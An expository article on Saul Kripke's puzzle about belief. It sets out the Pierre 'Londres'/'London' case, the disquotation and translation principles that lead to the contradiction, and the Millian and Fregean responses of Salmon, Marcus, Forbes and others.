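# Kripke's puzzle about belief

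## Pierre's case and how the contradiction is derived

Kripke's puzzle about belief is a problem in the philosophy of language about how people report what others believe. In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), Saul Kripke described Pierre, a Frenchman who thinks well of a distant city he calls "Londres", later moves to London, and comes to think badly of it without learning that it is the same city. If we report his beliefs as we report everyone else's, we end up saying that this sensible man believes both that London is pretty and that it is not pretty. With one more assumption, almost as ordinary, we end up saying that he both believes and does not believe that London is pretty. Kripke offered no solution. He claimed only that "the puzzle is a puzzle" and that any account of belief must eventually deal with it.

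### Belief reports and names

A belief report is a sentence of the form "A believes that p", such as "Marie believes that London is pretty". On the standard analysis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* sets out, the words after "that" specify a proposition, and the report ascribes to Marie a belief in that proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false, believed or doubted. "London is pretty" and "Londres est jolie" are different sentences, but on the ordinary view they express the same proposition, and someone who speaks only French and someone who speaks only English can both believe it.

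A de dicto belief report gives the content of the belief, while a de re report identifies an object and what someone believes of it, leaving open how the believer thinks of that object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives the example of Sally, who looks across a room at a laughing man and says to herself "He is happy", not recognising him as her brother. It is true of Sally's brother that Sally believes him to be happy (de re). But "Sally believes that her brother is happy" seems false if it is taken as giving the content of her belief (de dicto).

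Kripke's puzzle concerns only de dicto reports. De re reports by definition allow us to swap one name or description of the object for another, so they cannot show any difference between names. They also make Pierre's situation look less puzzling than it is. We can say that he believes of a certain city that it is pretty and believes of the same city that it is not, much as someone might admire a masked singer and dislike the man behind the mask. Kripke instead asks whether Pierre believes *that London is pretty*.

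The background to the question is an old dispute about names. Millianism, named after John Stuart Mill, is the view that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, so for a Millian "Cicero was lazy" and "Tully was lazy" say the same thing. Fregeanism, named after Gottlob Frege, is the view that a name also has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer, and that this sense matters to what is believed. Kripke follows the common practice of explaining a name's sense by the properties a speaker would use to identify its bearer. Asked who Aristotle was, one speaker might answer that he was the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great, and another that he was the man from Stagira who studied with Plato. The name then has a different sense for each speaker, though both use it for the same man.

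Belief reports had long seemed to support Frege's view over Mill's, since a person can apparently believe that Tully denounced Catiline without believing that Cicero did. Kripke, who had leaned towards Mill in his earlier lectures *Naming and Necessity*, used Pierre's case to test whether Mill's view caused the problem with such reports.

### Pierre

At the start of the story Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. He has heard a good deal about London, which he calls "Londres", and on the strength of it he says "Londres est jolie". (French speakers find "jolie" an odd word for a city, as Powell (2011) notes in *How to refrain from answering Kripke's puzzle*, but nothing turns on it.)

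Pierre then moves to London, to an unattractive district that he and his neighbours hardly ever leave. Nobody there knows French. He picks up English by talking with people, and no one ever tells him which English words correspond to which French ones. He learns to call the city he lives in "London". His neighbours have had little education, and the few facts they can tell him about the city overlap very little with what he heard in France. He is unimpressed by what he sees, so he comes to assent to "London is not pretty" and has no inclination to assent to "London is pretty".

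Pierre takes back nothing he said in French. He still says "Londres est jolie" with as much conviction as before, because he assumes that the ugly city he lives in and the pretty one he heard about are two different places.

The way Pierre learns English matters because, had he learned it from a dictionary, his failure to connect "London" with "Londres" would look like a gap in his command of the language. His English neighbours could not make that connection either, and nobody doubts that they speak English. In France, likewise, he was no different from any other Frenchman who had never crossed the Channel. Salmon's *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* lists these features as numbered hypotheses: Pierre is a normal speaker of French and a normal speaker of English, he is rational, he interprets the sentences with care, and he is not hiding his opinions. All of this is true by stipulation.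 A critic who claims that nobody could be a normal speaker of both languages and fail to know that London is Londres needs a test of normality that Pierre fails and that monolingual speakers of each language pass.

### Disquotation and translation

Kripke infers Pierre's beliefs from his words using the disquotation principle, which holds that if a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then that speaker believes that p. The same English sentence must replace "p" inside and outside the quotation marks. That sentence must contain no ambiguities and no words such as "you", whose reference shifts with the occasion. For example, a woman who agrees with "You are wonderful" when it is said to her friend does not thereby believe that someone else addressed as "you" is wonderful.

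The principle applies only when a *normal* speaker assents *sincerely* and *on reflection*. A *normal* speaker uses the words of the sentence in the standard way and combines them by the usual grammar. For "London is pretty", this means using "London" as a name of London and "is pretty" to say that it is pretty. *On reflection* excludes slips, inattention and passing confusion about what one's words mean. Kripke gives the example of a man who accepts "Jones is a doctor" but not "Jones is a physician". Either he does not properly understand one of the two words or a little thought would correct him, and until it does, the principle cannot be used to determine what he believes. Pierre, by contrast, could reflect at length on the meanings of his words without discovering that "London" and "Londres" name the same city. *Sincerely* excludes lying, acting and irony. Salmon adds "under normal circumstances"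 to exclude cases such as a hypnotized speaker who signals assent while meaning to dissent.

Kripke thought the principle was self-evident with the qualifications in place. Later writers have questioned how good a guide assent is to belief, but people infer belief from assent every day.

The strengthened disquotation principle adds the converse, that if a normal speaker who is not reticent has no disposition to assent to "p", then that speaker does not believe that p. The condition about reticence excludes people who keep a belief to themselves out of shyness, for secrecy, or to avoid giving offence. This claim is bolder than the simple principle because a failure to assent can have many causes, and it is hard to be sure that a short list of exceptions covers them all.

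The English disquotation principle does not cover Pierre's French sentences, so Kripke also assumes a French version, stated in French. He adds the translation principle, on which any translation of a true sentence is also true in the other language. Translators sometimes break this rule. A French history book may print Patrick Henry's cry for liberty or death in French, as if those had been his words, though he spoke English. The translator cares more about conveying what Henry meant than about reporting his exact words. Salmon therefore limits the principle to literal translation, which preserves content, and regards this version as the least doubtful assumption in the puzzle.

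### The derivation

The argument can now run step by step.

1. Pierre is a normal French speaker, and on reflection he sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. So, by the French disquotation principle: Pierre croit que Londres est jolie.
3. So the sentence "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French.
4. The English translation of that sentence is "Pierre believes that London is pretty", so by the translation principle this English sentence is true.
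5. So Pierre believes that London is pretty.
6. Pierre is also a normal English speaker, and on reflection he sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
7. So, by the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
8. Pierre is not reticent, and he has no disposition to assent to "London is pretty".
9. So, by the converse disquotation principle, Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.

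Steps 3 and 5 pass from a sentence to the claim that the sentence is true, and back. They look pedantic, and Kripke leaves them unstated in his main text. The argument does not assume Millianism or use a rule of substitution, and it never replaces one English name with another for the same thing. Kripke also almost entirely avoids talk of propositions in the argument because, as Salmon explains, he wanted the puzzle to rest on as little theory as possible.

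Steps 5 and 7 attribute contradictory beliefs to Pierre without contradicting each other. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" can both be true, since people sometimes hold conflicting beliefs. Deriving a paradox requires two further premises, that Pierre is rational and that a rational person does not believe something and its negation at the same time. Frances, in *Saul Kripke*, calls the second premise Consistency and observes that Kripke never states it explicitly, although most philosophers think his argument depends on it. Sider's teaching handout, *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, lists it as a "logical principle" beside the other assumptions.

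Steps 5 and 9 are a more serious problem. Pierre cannot both believe and not believe that London is pretty, however muddled he is. This contradiction is in our description of him rather than in his beliefs, and deriving it requires no premise about rationality. Kripke shows this with a variation on the story. In it, Pierre's neighbours think that people who never leave their own ugly streets have no right to an opinion about the city as a whole, and Pierre comes to agree. He now assents to neither "London is pretty" nor "London is not pretty". Step 7 can no longer be derived, so the contradictory beliefs are gone, but steps 5 and 9 can still be derived.

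Because of this difference, giving up the converse principle would solve only part of the puzzle. It would remove the contradiction between 5 and 9 and let us keep everything else. Losing the converse may not matter much, since it was always more open to objection than the other half of the strengthened principle. But Pierre would still have contradictory beliefs, because those follow from the simple principle, which seemed self-evident.

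### Four verdicts on Pierre

Kripke also presents the problem without the formal principles, by asking which beliefs we could attribute to Pierre once he lives in London. We could credit him with only the belief he expresses in English, only the one he expresses in French, neither, or both. These are the only options, and Kripke finds each unacceptable.

It is hard to deny that Pierre ever had the belief he expressed in French, that London is pretty. While he lived in France he was just like Marie, a Frenchwoman who knows no English and firmly asserts "Londres est jolie". If Pierre's later move could show that he had never believed that London is pretty, then whether Marie believes it now would depend on whether she someday moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English there. We could not safely ascribe the belief to any French speaker, since any of them might later do the same.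 It is also hard to say that Pierre has given up the belief, because he insists that he has not changed his mind and he still says everything he used to say in French. Someone who knew nothing of his life in England would readily say that he still thinks London is pretty, and Kripke thinks that person would be right. The strength of these objections may explain why Powell, surveying the published replies, found it much harder to locate defenders of a simple "no" than of a simple "yes" to the question whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

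Denying that Pierre believes London is not pretty raises a parallel difficulty. Apart from his French past, he is just like his neighbours, who certainly believe that London is not pretty. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French, everything he learned in France, and all his memories of living there. After the shock nothing distinguishes him from his neighbours, so if they believe that London is not pretty, he does too. But a shock that only destroys memories and knowledge cannot have given him a new belief, so he must have had it beforehand. Someone could deny the premise that such a shock cannot create a belief, but they would then have to hold that knowing French had kept Pierre from believing what all his neighbours believed, on the same evidence and in the same words.

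Denying that Pierre has either belief raises all the same problems. We would have to say that he has lost a belief he sincerely says he still holds, and we would have to ask whether he would gain an opinion about London if he forgot France.

The remaining option is to say that Pierre has both beliefs, as the simple disquotation principle implies. Kripke objects that this would wrongly convict Pierre of inconsistency. Pierre could be a leading logician who would never let contradictory beliefs pass. In Kripke's view, anyone who has contradictory beliefs can in principle notice and correct them, which is why we blame people more for contradicting themselves than for merely being wrong. But Pierre, Kripke writes, "lacks information, not logical acumen". As long as he does not know that the two names stand for one city, he cannot work out by logic alone that one of his beliefs must be false.

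In a variation of the case, Pierre said in France only the more cautious "Si New York est jolie, Londres est jolie aussi" (if New York is pretty, London is pretty too). In London he comes to say "London is not pretty". Reported in the usual way, he believes that if New York is pretty, so is London, and he believes that London is not pretty. It follows by the elementary rule of modus tollens that New York is not pretty. Yet Pierre cannot draw this conclusion, and it would be a fallacy if he did, since for all he knows his two premises are about different cities. If he suspects that New York is pretty, he might instead conclude that "Londres" and "London" probably name two places. Here we have not ascribed a belief and its negation to him, but the beliefs we report fail to support the inferences that such beliefs ought to support.

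Kripke's argument against attributing both beliefs to Pierre depends on the assumption that a rational person can always detect and correct contradictory beliefs by logic alone. Someone who does attribute both beliefs to him can reply that Pierre is a counterexample. Kripke's arguments against the other verdicts don't need this assumption, because they only compare Pierre with his countrymen or his neighbours.

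### "The city he calls 'Londres'"

The difficulty can seem merely verbal, because we can describe Pierre's situation completely without contradiction. He assents to one sentence and not to the other, uses each language normally, and does not realise that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. He believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not.

Kripke accepts that such descriptions are accurate, and that some may in a sense be complete, but he denies that they answer the question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. We often ask this kind of question about other people, and we answer it easily for Marie or the neighbours. Using terms that avoid the question does not change our rules for answering it, and those rules still lead to a contradiction. Kripke compares the situation to the logical paradoxes, where the task is to find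 principles that are intuitively sound, permit the inferences we normally make, and do not lead to absurdity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, the puzzle is about belief attributions, so an account of what goes on in Pierre's head does not settle it.

The substitute description also fails to capture the sense of Pierre's French sentence. The phrase "the city he calls 'Londres'" mentions the French name instead of using it, but when Pierre said "Londres est jolie" he was talking about a city, not about what he calls it. Kripke makes this point in a note about "Angleterre", and it applies equally here. Marie said the same words as Pierre, with the same understanding, and we say outright that she believes that London is pretty. If that plain report is good enough for her, anyone who uses the longer phrase for Pierre still has to explain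 how moving house and learning a second language made the plain report unavailable for him.

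## The Millian answer: Pierre believes both

A Millian can answer Kripke's question by saying that Pierre believes both a proposition and its negation. On the Millian view, "Londres" and "London" each contribute the same city to the proposition a sentence expresses, so Pierre has accepted a proposition in French and its negation in English. Many philosophers would have dismissed this answer because they thought belief reports had already refuted Millianism.

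### Jones on Cicero and Tully

The standard refutation concerns Jones, a normal English speaker who uses "Cicero" and "Tully" as names of the Roman orator without knowing that they name one man. On reflection he sincerely assents to "Cicero was bald" and to "Tully was not bald". As Kripke sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. By the disquotation principle, Jones believes that Cicero was bald.
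2. By the same principle, Jones believes that Tully was not bald.
3. Suppose that substitution never changes the truth of a belief report.
4. Then, since Jones believes that Cicero was bald, he believes that Tully was bald.
5. So Jones has contradictory beliefs.
6. But Jones does not have contradictory beliefs. He may be a brilliant logician and still have no way of working out that one of his beliefs is false.
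7. So substitution sometimes does change the truth of a belief report.

Millians seem to need the supposition in line 3. If "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" express the same proposition, then anyone who believes that Cicero was bald believes that Tully was bald. The converse disquotation principle strengthens the argument. Jones has no tendency to assent to "Tully was bald", so by this principle he does not believe that Tully was bald. By substitution he does believe it, so now it is we who contradict ourselves.

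Philosophers have often taken this argument to support Frege, but Kripke points out that a strict Fregean cannot state it so simply. On the strict view, Jones must attach different senses to the two names. We do not, so at least one of the names means something different in his idiolect, and we cannot report his beliefs just by repeating his sentences. A Fregean can still reach the conclusion by a longer route. But the simple version, which was supposed to persuade people with no theory of names, works only if Jones shares the words "Cicero" and "Tully" with the rest of us.

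### Is substitution to blame?

Like Jones, Pierre ends up with apparently contradictory beliefs, but without any substitution of names. Kripke thinks the two cases have the same source. He suggests that replacing "Cicero" with "Tully" is roughly a translation of English into itself that changes no other words. If the ordinary translation of "Londres" as "London" leads to the same absurdity, we have no special reason to single out substitution as the problem in Jones's case.

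He compares the philosophers who reject substitution with a mathematician who sets out to refute a hypothesis in topology. The mathematician derives a contradiction from the hypothesis, but in doing so he assumes that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This assumption looks obvious but is inconsistent by itself: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to be a member of itself if and only if it was not. So the contradiction is no evidence against the topological hypothesis. Kripke adds in a note that, as he understands it, Burali-Forti made this kind of mistake when he first thought he had proved that the ordinal numbers are not linearly ordered.

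The comparison is not exact, because the disquotation principle does not produce a contradiction by itself. Deriving one in Pierre's case also requires the translation principle and an assumption about rational people. So one could keep disquotation and reject both substitution and the translation of "Londres" as "London", perhaps because the names differ in sense. Kripke allows for this. He says his point holds even if we derive the second contradiction by replacing the topological hypothesis with some other premise that seems obvious, because then we no longer know which premise is false. That seems right, but substitution could still be at fault. Those who say it is only have to explain why an ordinary translation leads to the same problem.

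Kripke even uses translation to "prove" substitution. Hebrew has two names for Germany, roughly "Ashkenaz" (perhaps somewhat archaic) and "Germaniah", and translators render both as "Germany". We can translate any true Hebrew sentence containing "Ashkenaz", including a belief report, into English and then back into Hebrew using "Germaniah". By the translation principle, both steps preserve truth, so the sentence is still true after the change of name. Yet a Hebrew speaker who does not know that the names stand for one country might assent to a sentence with "Ashkenaz" and dissent from the same sentence with "Germaniah", and disquotation then gives the usual disproof of substitution. Kripke concedes that this case is slightly less conclusive than Pierre's, since "Londres" is the French version of "London" and the two Hebrew names are not related in quite that way, so a critic could call one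 of the translations loose. But often we can't discern any difference in meaning between the names, and it is hard to see what Hebrew would lose if it had only one of them.

Kripke concludes that, as things stand, it would be "foolish to draw any conclusion, positive or negative, about substitutivity", and that there is even less warrant for using supposed failures of substitution to settle what names mean. He does not claim that co-referring names are interchangeable in belief reports, or that they make the same contribution to simple sentences. He says that the spirit of his earlier work favours keeping to a Millian line as far as is feasible, but he does not endorse Millianism. Salmon observes that Kripke is not neutral either. Kripke removes an objection to Millianism and then flatly rejects the most natural Millian verdict on Pierre, that Pierre has contradictory beliefs.

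### Salmon's guises

Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, accepts that verdict and tries to make it bearable. The theory comes from his earlier book *Frege's Puzzle*. We usually think of believing as a relation between a person and a proposition. Salmon analyses it by means of a relation with three places, BEL, which holds between a person, a proposition and a guise, the guise being the way the person takes the proposition. To stand in this relation is to agree inwardly to the proposition when taking it in that way. He then lays down three conditions:

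- A believes p if and only if there is some guise g such that A is familiar with p by means of g, and BEL(A, p, g).
- A may believe p by standing in BEL to p and one such guise, without standing in BEL to p and every guise by means of which A is familiar with p.
- A withholds belief from p if and only if there is some guise g such that A is familiar with p by means of g, and not BEL(A, p, g).

Together, the conditions allow someone to believe a proposition and withhold belief from it at the same time. A person *fails* to believe it only if there is no guise under which they accept it.

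In Pierre's case, each guise goes with a sentence. He stands in BEL to the proposition that London is pretty under the guise that goes with "Londres est jolie", but not under the one that goes with "London is pretty". He also stands in BEL to its negation under the guise that goes with "London is not pretty". So he believes that London is pretty, withholds belief from that same proposition, and believes that London is not pretty. Likewise, Jones does have contradictory beliefs about Cicero's hair, and line 6 of the argument against substitution is false.

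Salmon takes this further than he needs to. Pierre might mix his two languages and say, "Londres is pretty but London is not." He understands every word, so on Salmon's view he believes the whole conjunction, that London is pretty and that it is not, without ascribing to London the single property of being both pretty and not pretty. In the same way, he can believe that London is prettier than London without believing that London is prettier than itself.

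Salmon says little about what guises are. He stipulates that a fully rational person with conflicting attitudes to a proposition must be taking it under different guises, and he admits that this is too vague to be a developed theory. But if it is true by definition that a rational Pierre has two guises for one proposition, we cannot explain how he stays rational merely by saying that he has two. We have to explain it by his history, in which he learned the two names separately and nobody told him that they name the same city.

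### Why assent shows belief and failure to assent does not

On this theory the simple disquotation principle is almost trivial. Someone who sincerely assents to a sentence they understand accepts the proposition it expresses under the guise that goes with that sentence, and accepting a proposition under one guise is enough to believe it. In his later note on the puzzle, Salmon argues that the principle is "virtually analytic", meaning that it follows more or less from what its terms mean. He defines "normal speaker" and "reflection" much as Kripke does, so that a normal speaker, on reflection, takes a commonplace sentence to express exactly the proposition it does express. A speaker assents sincerely if they assent because they believe the proposition they take the sentence to express. So a normal speaker who sincerely assents to such a sentence on reflection believes the proposition it expresses.

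One may feel that this conclusion rests entirely on the last definition. If sincere assent is by definition assent that comes from belief, then anyone who doubts that Pierre believes that London is pretty will also doubt that his assent to "Londres est jolie" is sincere in this sense. Salmon discusses a similar worry about one of his alternative definitions of reflection, and replies that no single stipulation about Pierre settles what he believes. We also need, for example, the stipulation that he takes his French sentence to mean what it means in French, which someone could also reject. Salmon reads Kripke as leaning towards the view that reports about people like Pierre are neither true nor false, and thinks this view arguably leads to the claim that the phrase "the proposition 'Londres est jolie' expresses" refers to nothing. But then Marie, who has never left France, would not count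 as a normal French speaker in Salmon's sense either, which makes it hard to resist his conclusion for Pierre alone.

On the Millian answer, the converse principle is false. Pierre's refusal to assent to "London is pretty" shows that he does not accept the proposition under his English guise, but he may still accept it under another. According to Salmon, the converse is appealing because we naturally assume that if someone believes something, takes a sentence to express it, and is willing to reveal the belief, they will be disposed to assent to the sentence. Pierre meets all these conditions with "London is pretty", yet he does not assent. We therefore have to withdraw the claim that he does not believe that London is pretty, which removes the contradiction from our description of him. Salmon calls this strong version of the puzzle "virtually an ironclad proof" that the converse is false,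 though the proof works only for those who accept the simple principle and the translation principle.

This commits Salmon to the slightly odd view that Pierre can be wrong about his own beliefs even after long thought. Asked in English, Pierre would say that he does not believe that London is pretty, when in fact he does. Salmon holds that if you conclude after careful reflection that you believe something, you are normally guaranteed to be right, but if you conclude that you do not, there is only some likelihood that you are right.

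### A logician who cannot draw the conclusion

Kripke's main objection to the Millian verdict is that a logician would notice contradictory beliefs and correct them. His modus tollens case raises the same difficulty with beliefs that do not contradict each other. On the Millian view, the more cautious Pierre believes that London is pretty if New York is, and also that London is not pretty. These beliefs entail that New York is not pretty, yet he cannot draw that conclusion.

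Salmon argues that the objection relies on two principles that nobody had thought to question. The first is that if a rational person believes p, wonders whether q, knows that q follows trivially from p and has time to think, then that person will either come to believe q or give up p. The second is that such a person would be justified in doing so. Let p be the conjunction of Pierre's two premises and q the proposition that New York is not pretty. Pierre knows that p entails q, as he would say at once if someone put the whole argument to him in English. He also knows that he believes p, because he would say so in his mixture of languages. But he does not recognise that the proposition he believes is the one that entails q. He takes the proposition that London is pretty if New York is for two independent propositions, much as he takes London for two cities.

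A defender of the principles might say that someone who knows that he believes p, and knows that p entails q, can easily combine the two. Salmon replies that combining them is itself an inference of the kind in dispute, so this defence is circular. He diagnoses the original objection similarly. Pierre can know that he has the two beliefs about London, and know that the two propositions contradict each other, without being in a position to see that he has contradictory beliefs.

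He repairs the principle of justification so that it takes account of guises. If I accept a proposition in the way one sentence presents it, and a second sentence follows from the first by logical form alone, then I am justified in accepting the proposition the second sentence expresses, in the way that the second sentence presents it. This gives the right result for Pierre, because "New York is not pretty" does not follow by form alone from two sentences when one contains "Londres" and the other "London".

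I think most readers would grant that the reply meets the charge of irrationality. But it makes whether Pierre should draw a conclusion depend on the guises under which he believes propositions, as well as on which propositions he believes. Salmon mentions a complaint by the philosopher Steven Wagner that replies of this sort are too reminiscent of Frege. Salmon's theory does differ from Frege's, since it keeps guises out of the propositions believed and out of the literal content of belief reports. But someone who expects the content of a belief to explain how the believer reasons with it will take the modus tollens case as a sign that Salmon has the contents wrong.

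### What still sounds wrong

The harder problem for Salmon is that his theory conflicts with how we ordinarily talk about belief. His example is Lois Lane, who does not know that the reporter Clark Kent is the hero Superman. On his theory, "Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent is Superman" is true, because she accepts that proposition when she meets it in the form "Superman is Superman". "Lois Lane does not realise that Clark Kent is Superman" is then false, though everyone who knows the story would say it. On the same theory, it is false that Pierre does not realise that London is Londres.

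Salmon gives three reasons why we get this wrong. We may confuse the claim about Lois with the claim that she does not realise the *sentence* "Clark Kent is Superman" is true. We also notice that she withholds belief from the proposition when we put it to her in those words, and wrongly infer that she does not believe it at all. And we customarily use belief reports to convey something about the guise as well as the proposition, although the guise is not part of the report's content.

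Stephen Schiffer objected that people who say that Lois does not realise who Clark Kent is think they are saying something true, not hinting at a truth by saying something false. Salmon agrees that they think this, but replies that speakers can mistake what a sentence usually conveys for what it means. For example, "Jane became pregnant and she got married" normally suggests that the pregnancy came first, and some people would call the sentence false if the wedding came first. Salmon also argues that guises are not part of the content of belief reports. Suppose that Floyd claims that Superman is mild-mannered, and that Lois believes anything Floyd says about Superman. It follows that Lois believes that Superman is mild-mannered. This would not follow if the conclusion included the words or the guise under which she believes it, because the premises contain no information about either.

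This makes it easier to see how ordinary speakers could be mistaken, but Salmon still attributes a great deal of error to them. He accepts our inference from assent to belief but rejects our inference from refusal to assent to lack of belief. The analysis in terms of guises gives him a principled reason to treat the two inferences differently. Someone who is not already drawn to Millianism might prefer to treat both kinds of judgement as evidence about what belief reports mean.

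### Marcus on believing the impossible

Ruth Barcan Marcus, who like Mill held that a name means only its bearer, tried to avoid contradictory beliefs by amending disquotation. In "A Proposed Solution to a Puzzle about Belief" (1981), she proposed that nobody can believe what is impossible. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, states the resulting principle that if a normal English speaker assents to "p", *and p is possible*, then the speaker believes that p. She thought that just as you cannot know that p unless p is the case, you cannot believe that p unless p could be the case. She said that if she learned that Tully is Cicero after claiming to believe otherwise, she would say that she had been mistaken in claiming to have that belief, not that she had changed her mind.

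On Marcus's view, which Salmon rejects, Pierre does not believe that London is pretty and London is not pretty, even if he assents to a mixed-language version of that sentence, because it describes something impossible. But his two separate assents both pass her test, since London could be pretty and could also fail to be pretty. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, confirms that this was her position: a person can have beliefs that cannot all be true together, but cannot have a single belief that could not be true. So her answer to Kripke's question is also that Pierre believes both. Kripke's puzzle does not depend on Pierre believing the conjunction, and his objection that a logician would not let such a pair of beliefs pass applies to her answer as much as to Salmon's. Olsson makes much the same criticism, that believing two jointly incompatible things seems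 almost as bad as believing a contradiction.

He suggests a stronger requirement, that all of a person's beliefs must be possible together. That would stop us from attributing both beliefs to Pierre, but as Olsson sees, it does not tell us which one to drop. If we amend disquotation to match, whichever sentence we consider first yields a belief and blocks the other. If we start with Pierre's French, he agrees with Marie but not with his neighbours, and the reverse is true if we start with his English. Kripke had already given reasons to reject both verdicts. Olsson himself doubts that there is any simple relationship between assent and belief.

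Even the weaker ban on impossible beliefs implies, awkwardly, that nobody has ever believed that 3 times 17 is 61. Brown (1991), in *Believing the impossible*, argues that if Marcus's defence of her view worked, it would justify rejecting many of our ordinary belief reports. Marcus later argued that beliefs guide action, so someone who really believed an impossibility would behave incoherently, which Pierre does not. Richard replies that how people act on a belief depends on how they are in touch with the things it is about, and not only on what they believe. He imagines a dog that puts down its piece of meat on a plank over a stream to fetch the piece it sees in the water, meaning to carry off both. The second piece is a reflection of the first, so the dog's plan is impossible, but its behaviour makes sense, and it did not get the belief by assenting to a sentence. In her last paper on the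 subject, Marcus presented her claim as a revision of our concept of belief and no longer as an account of the concept we have.

No such ban rules out the modus tollens case. Pierre's two premises are that London is pretty if New York is, and that London is not pretty. These can both be true, since both cities might be ugly, so they pass Marcus's test and Olsson's stronger one. Pierre believes both premises, yet he still cannot conclude that New York is not pretty.

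## The Fregean answer: "Londres" and "London" differ in sense

Fregeans explain more directly why Pierre cannot conclude that New York is not pretty. He attaches different senses to "Londres" and "London", so his two premises have less in common than they appear to in our English reports. Suppose he thinks of Londres as the distant city he heard praised in France, and of London as the city he lives in. He believes that if New York is pretty then so is the distant city, and that the city he lives in is not pretty, but it doesn't follow from these beliefs that New York is not pretty.

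The original case works the same way. When Pierre says "Londres est jolie", he accepts a thought that contains his sense of "Londres". ("Thought" is Frege's word for a proposition composed of senses.) When he says "London is not pretty", he denies a different thought, which contains his sense of "London". So he does not believe and deny the same thought. His two beliefs cannot both be true, since the two senses present the same city, but he would need geography, not just logic, to find that out.

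The difference in sense describes Pierre's mind, but Kripke asked whether an English sentence about him is true. On Frege's theory, a name after "believes that" stands for its usual sense instead of its usual bearer. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is then true if Pierre believes the thought containing the sense that "London" has in the report. But the reporter may attach a sense to "London" that matches neither of Pierre's. A Fregean still has to say whose sense counts and how closely the believer's sense must match it.

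### Strict and tolerant Fregeans

On a strict Fregean view, we may translate Pierre's "Londres" as "London" only if the two names have the same sense. Pierre attaches different senses to "Londres" and "London", so the sense we attach to "London" cannot match both. At least one of the two reports of his beliefs is therefore mistaken, and the contradiction does not arise.

Cristian Constantinescu defended a view of this kind in 2007, in an exchange with Laurence Goldstein. Goldstein's *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* discusses one of Constantinescu's examples, in which Pierre finally learns the truth and says, "Je viens de découvrir qu'on peut être simultanément à Londres et à London" (I have just discovered that one can be in Londres and in London at the same time). If we translate both names as "London", Pierre seems to be delighted by a triviality, so Constantinescu would leave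 "Londres" as it is. Goldstein objects that this mixes two languages, and a listener who speaks only one of them may not follow. He instead translates the sentence by mentioning both names and stating which language each belongs to.

That example shows that a translator sometimes has to add something, but not that "Londres" is the wrong French for "London". Goldstein's main objection is that Pierre uses "Londres" just as his compatriots do. If we can't translate the name when he uses it, we can't translate it when they do either, and we lose our ordinary way of reporting in English what French people think about London.

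A tolerant Fregean counts a belief report as true when the believer's sense is similar enough to the reporter's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for this view that doesn't depend on Pierre's case. We say things like "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics", although his mother, his students and his rivals surely think of him in different ways. If such a report were true only when all of them shared the speaker's sense of "Bob Smith", it would hardly ever be true.

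On the tolerant view, we can report Marie's and the neighbours' beliefs in the usual way. But Pierre's French sense is as close to ours as Marie's is, and his English sense is as close as his neighbours'. So he believes that London is pretty and he believes that London is not pretty, and it is false that he does not believe that London is pretty. Salmon reaches the same verdicts, but the tolerant Fregean, unlike Salmon, holds that the way someone thinks of a thing can make a report about them false, as when we say that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. To hold this, the Fregean needs a standard of similarity that is looser than having exactly the same sense but stricter than standing for the same thing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that such a middle ground may be hard to find.

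On Graeme Forbes's theory, the truth of a belief report depends partly on the conversation in which it is made. Crimmins (1993) explains in *So-Labeled Neo-Fregeanism* that, on this theory, a report is true if the believer accepts a thought that he would express with a "linguistic counterpart" of the reporter's sentence. While we are telling the French half of the story, the counterpart of our "London is pretty" is Pierre's "Londres est jolie", so it is true to say that he believes that London is pretty. When we reach the English half, the counterpart is his "London is pretty", so it is true to say that he does not believe it. Pierre has not changed, but the two reports are consistent, just as "It is raining" said on Monday is consistent with "It is not raining" said on Tuesday. In a later abstract, reproduced by The Logic Museum, Forbes holds that the puzzle concerns only the problems other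 people have in reporting a confused person's beliefs.

### One description, two cities

None of this tells us what a sense is. Against the usual answer, that it consists of identifying properties, Kripke argues that differences in such properties cannot explain the puzzle, because it arises even where there are none. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann could say of each only that he was a leading theoretical physicist. They can still wonder whether the two names belong to one physicist or to two. Similarly, Pierre might learn "Platon" in France and "Plato" in England, each as the name of a major Greek philosopher, and conclude that Platon was bald and Plato was not. (This example also tells against Goldstein's own solution, on which Pierre's French belief may concern only the parts of London he has seen in pictures. Plato does not come in districts.)

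A Fregean could reply that "a major Greek philosopher" fits many people, and so cannot be the sense of a name. Kripke then gives Pierre a description that fits only one city. In this version, Pierre has never seen England, but he still learns English without translating. He first learns in French that Londres is the capital of Angleterre and contains "le Palais de Buckingham", where the queen lives. He later learns in English that London is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace, where the queen lives. Then someone shows him a photograph of a miserable street and tells him, in English, that it is in London.

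Pierre need not conclude that London is Londres, even though we would say he believes that exactly one city fits the description and that both names stand for it. He can suppose that England and Angleterre are two countries, each with a queen and a palace, and he pronounces the palaces' names differently. We would report what he learned in French and in English in the same words, but he cannot combine the two.

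In *What's the 'Puzzle about Belief'?*, a paper in a student journal, Reiter objects that the senses must differ after all, since otherwise Pierre would have no reason to find one city pretty and the other not. Pierre does believe different things about them. But if every belief about the city were part of the name's sense, "London" would change its sense for him whenever he learned something new about the city, and he could never change his mind about one and the same thought. The classical theory includes in the sense only what identifies the bearer, and having an ugly street is not enough to identify London. Kripke even allows that Pierre's low opinion of London may rest on a feeling in his bones.

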